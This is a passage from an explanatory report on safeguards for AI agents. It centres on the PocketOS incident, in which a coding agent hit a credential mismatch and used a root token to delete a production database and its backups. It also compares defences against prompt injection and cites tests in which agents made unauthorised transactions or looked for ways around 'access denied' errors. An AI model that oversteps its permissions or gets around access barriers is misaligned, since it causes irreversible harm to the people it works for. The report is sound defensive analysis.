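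OpenAI also gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. In simulated office work with confusing instructions and permissions, the policy reduced the share of tasks in which Sol made unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data did not improve. Such a policy helps an agent avoid its own mistakes, but it offers less protection against injection, because the model that the attacker has misled also decides whether to ask.

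### A deletion without an attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent hit a credential mismatch and deleted a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway, to fix the problem.

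Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that a single request to Railway deleted the production database and all backups of the volume that held it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent had used a root token, a credential with very broad powers. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes significant data loss.

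None of these accounts mentions planted text. The agent made a bad decision about an ordinary obstacle, but Railway received the same kind of request that an agent under an attacker's influence would have sent. The table compares how each measure would probably have worked in the two situations.

| Measure | If planted text had asked for the deletion | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | Makes the deletion less likely | No direct help |
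| Filters for injected text | May catch the text | Nothing to catch |
| Rule of Two | Requires supervision if the agent has all three properties | May permit the agent, if it reads nothing untrusted |
| Tracking where values came from | Can block a target named by an outsider | Little help without a rule against deletion |
| Token for staging only | Railway refuses the request | Railway refuses the request |
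| Short-lived token | Helps only after it expires | Helps only after it expires |
| Sandbox without production credentials | The agent has no token to use | The agent has no token to use |
| Menu without deletion | The agent cannot make the request | The agent cannot make the request |
| Approval before any deletion | Works if the person reads the request | Works if the person reads the request |
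| Backups under a separate credential | The company can restore its data | The company can restore its data |

The measures that work in both columns restrict the action or make it reversible, regardless of why the agent attempted it. They also protect against a person typing the wrong command. Measures that depend on finding an attacker or tracing an attacker's influence help little when there is no attacker.

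Training can also reduce mistakes, though it has to be a different kind of training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that this model is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. In one OpenAI test, which resembles what happened at PocketOS, the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error and fails if it looks for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the tasks were low-stakes and the tests left out the usual safeguards, but an agent with a root token could do serious damage in a single such run.

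Nobody watching the screen could have understood the request and stopped it within nine seconds, so a check had to come before the deletion. Railway could have delayed the deletion or asked the account's owner to confirm it, and either check would have worked with any model or agent. PocketOS could also have stored a copy of its database with another provider, under a credential that the agent did not have.
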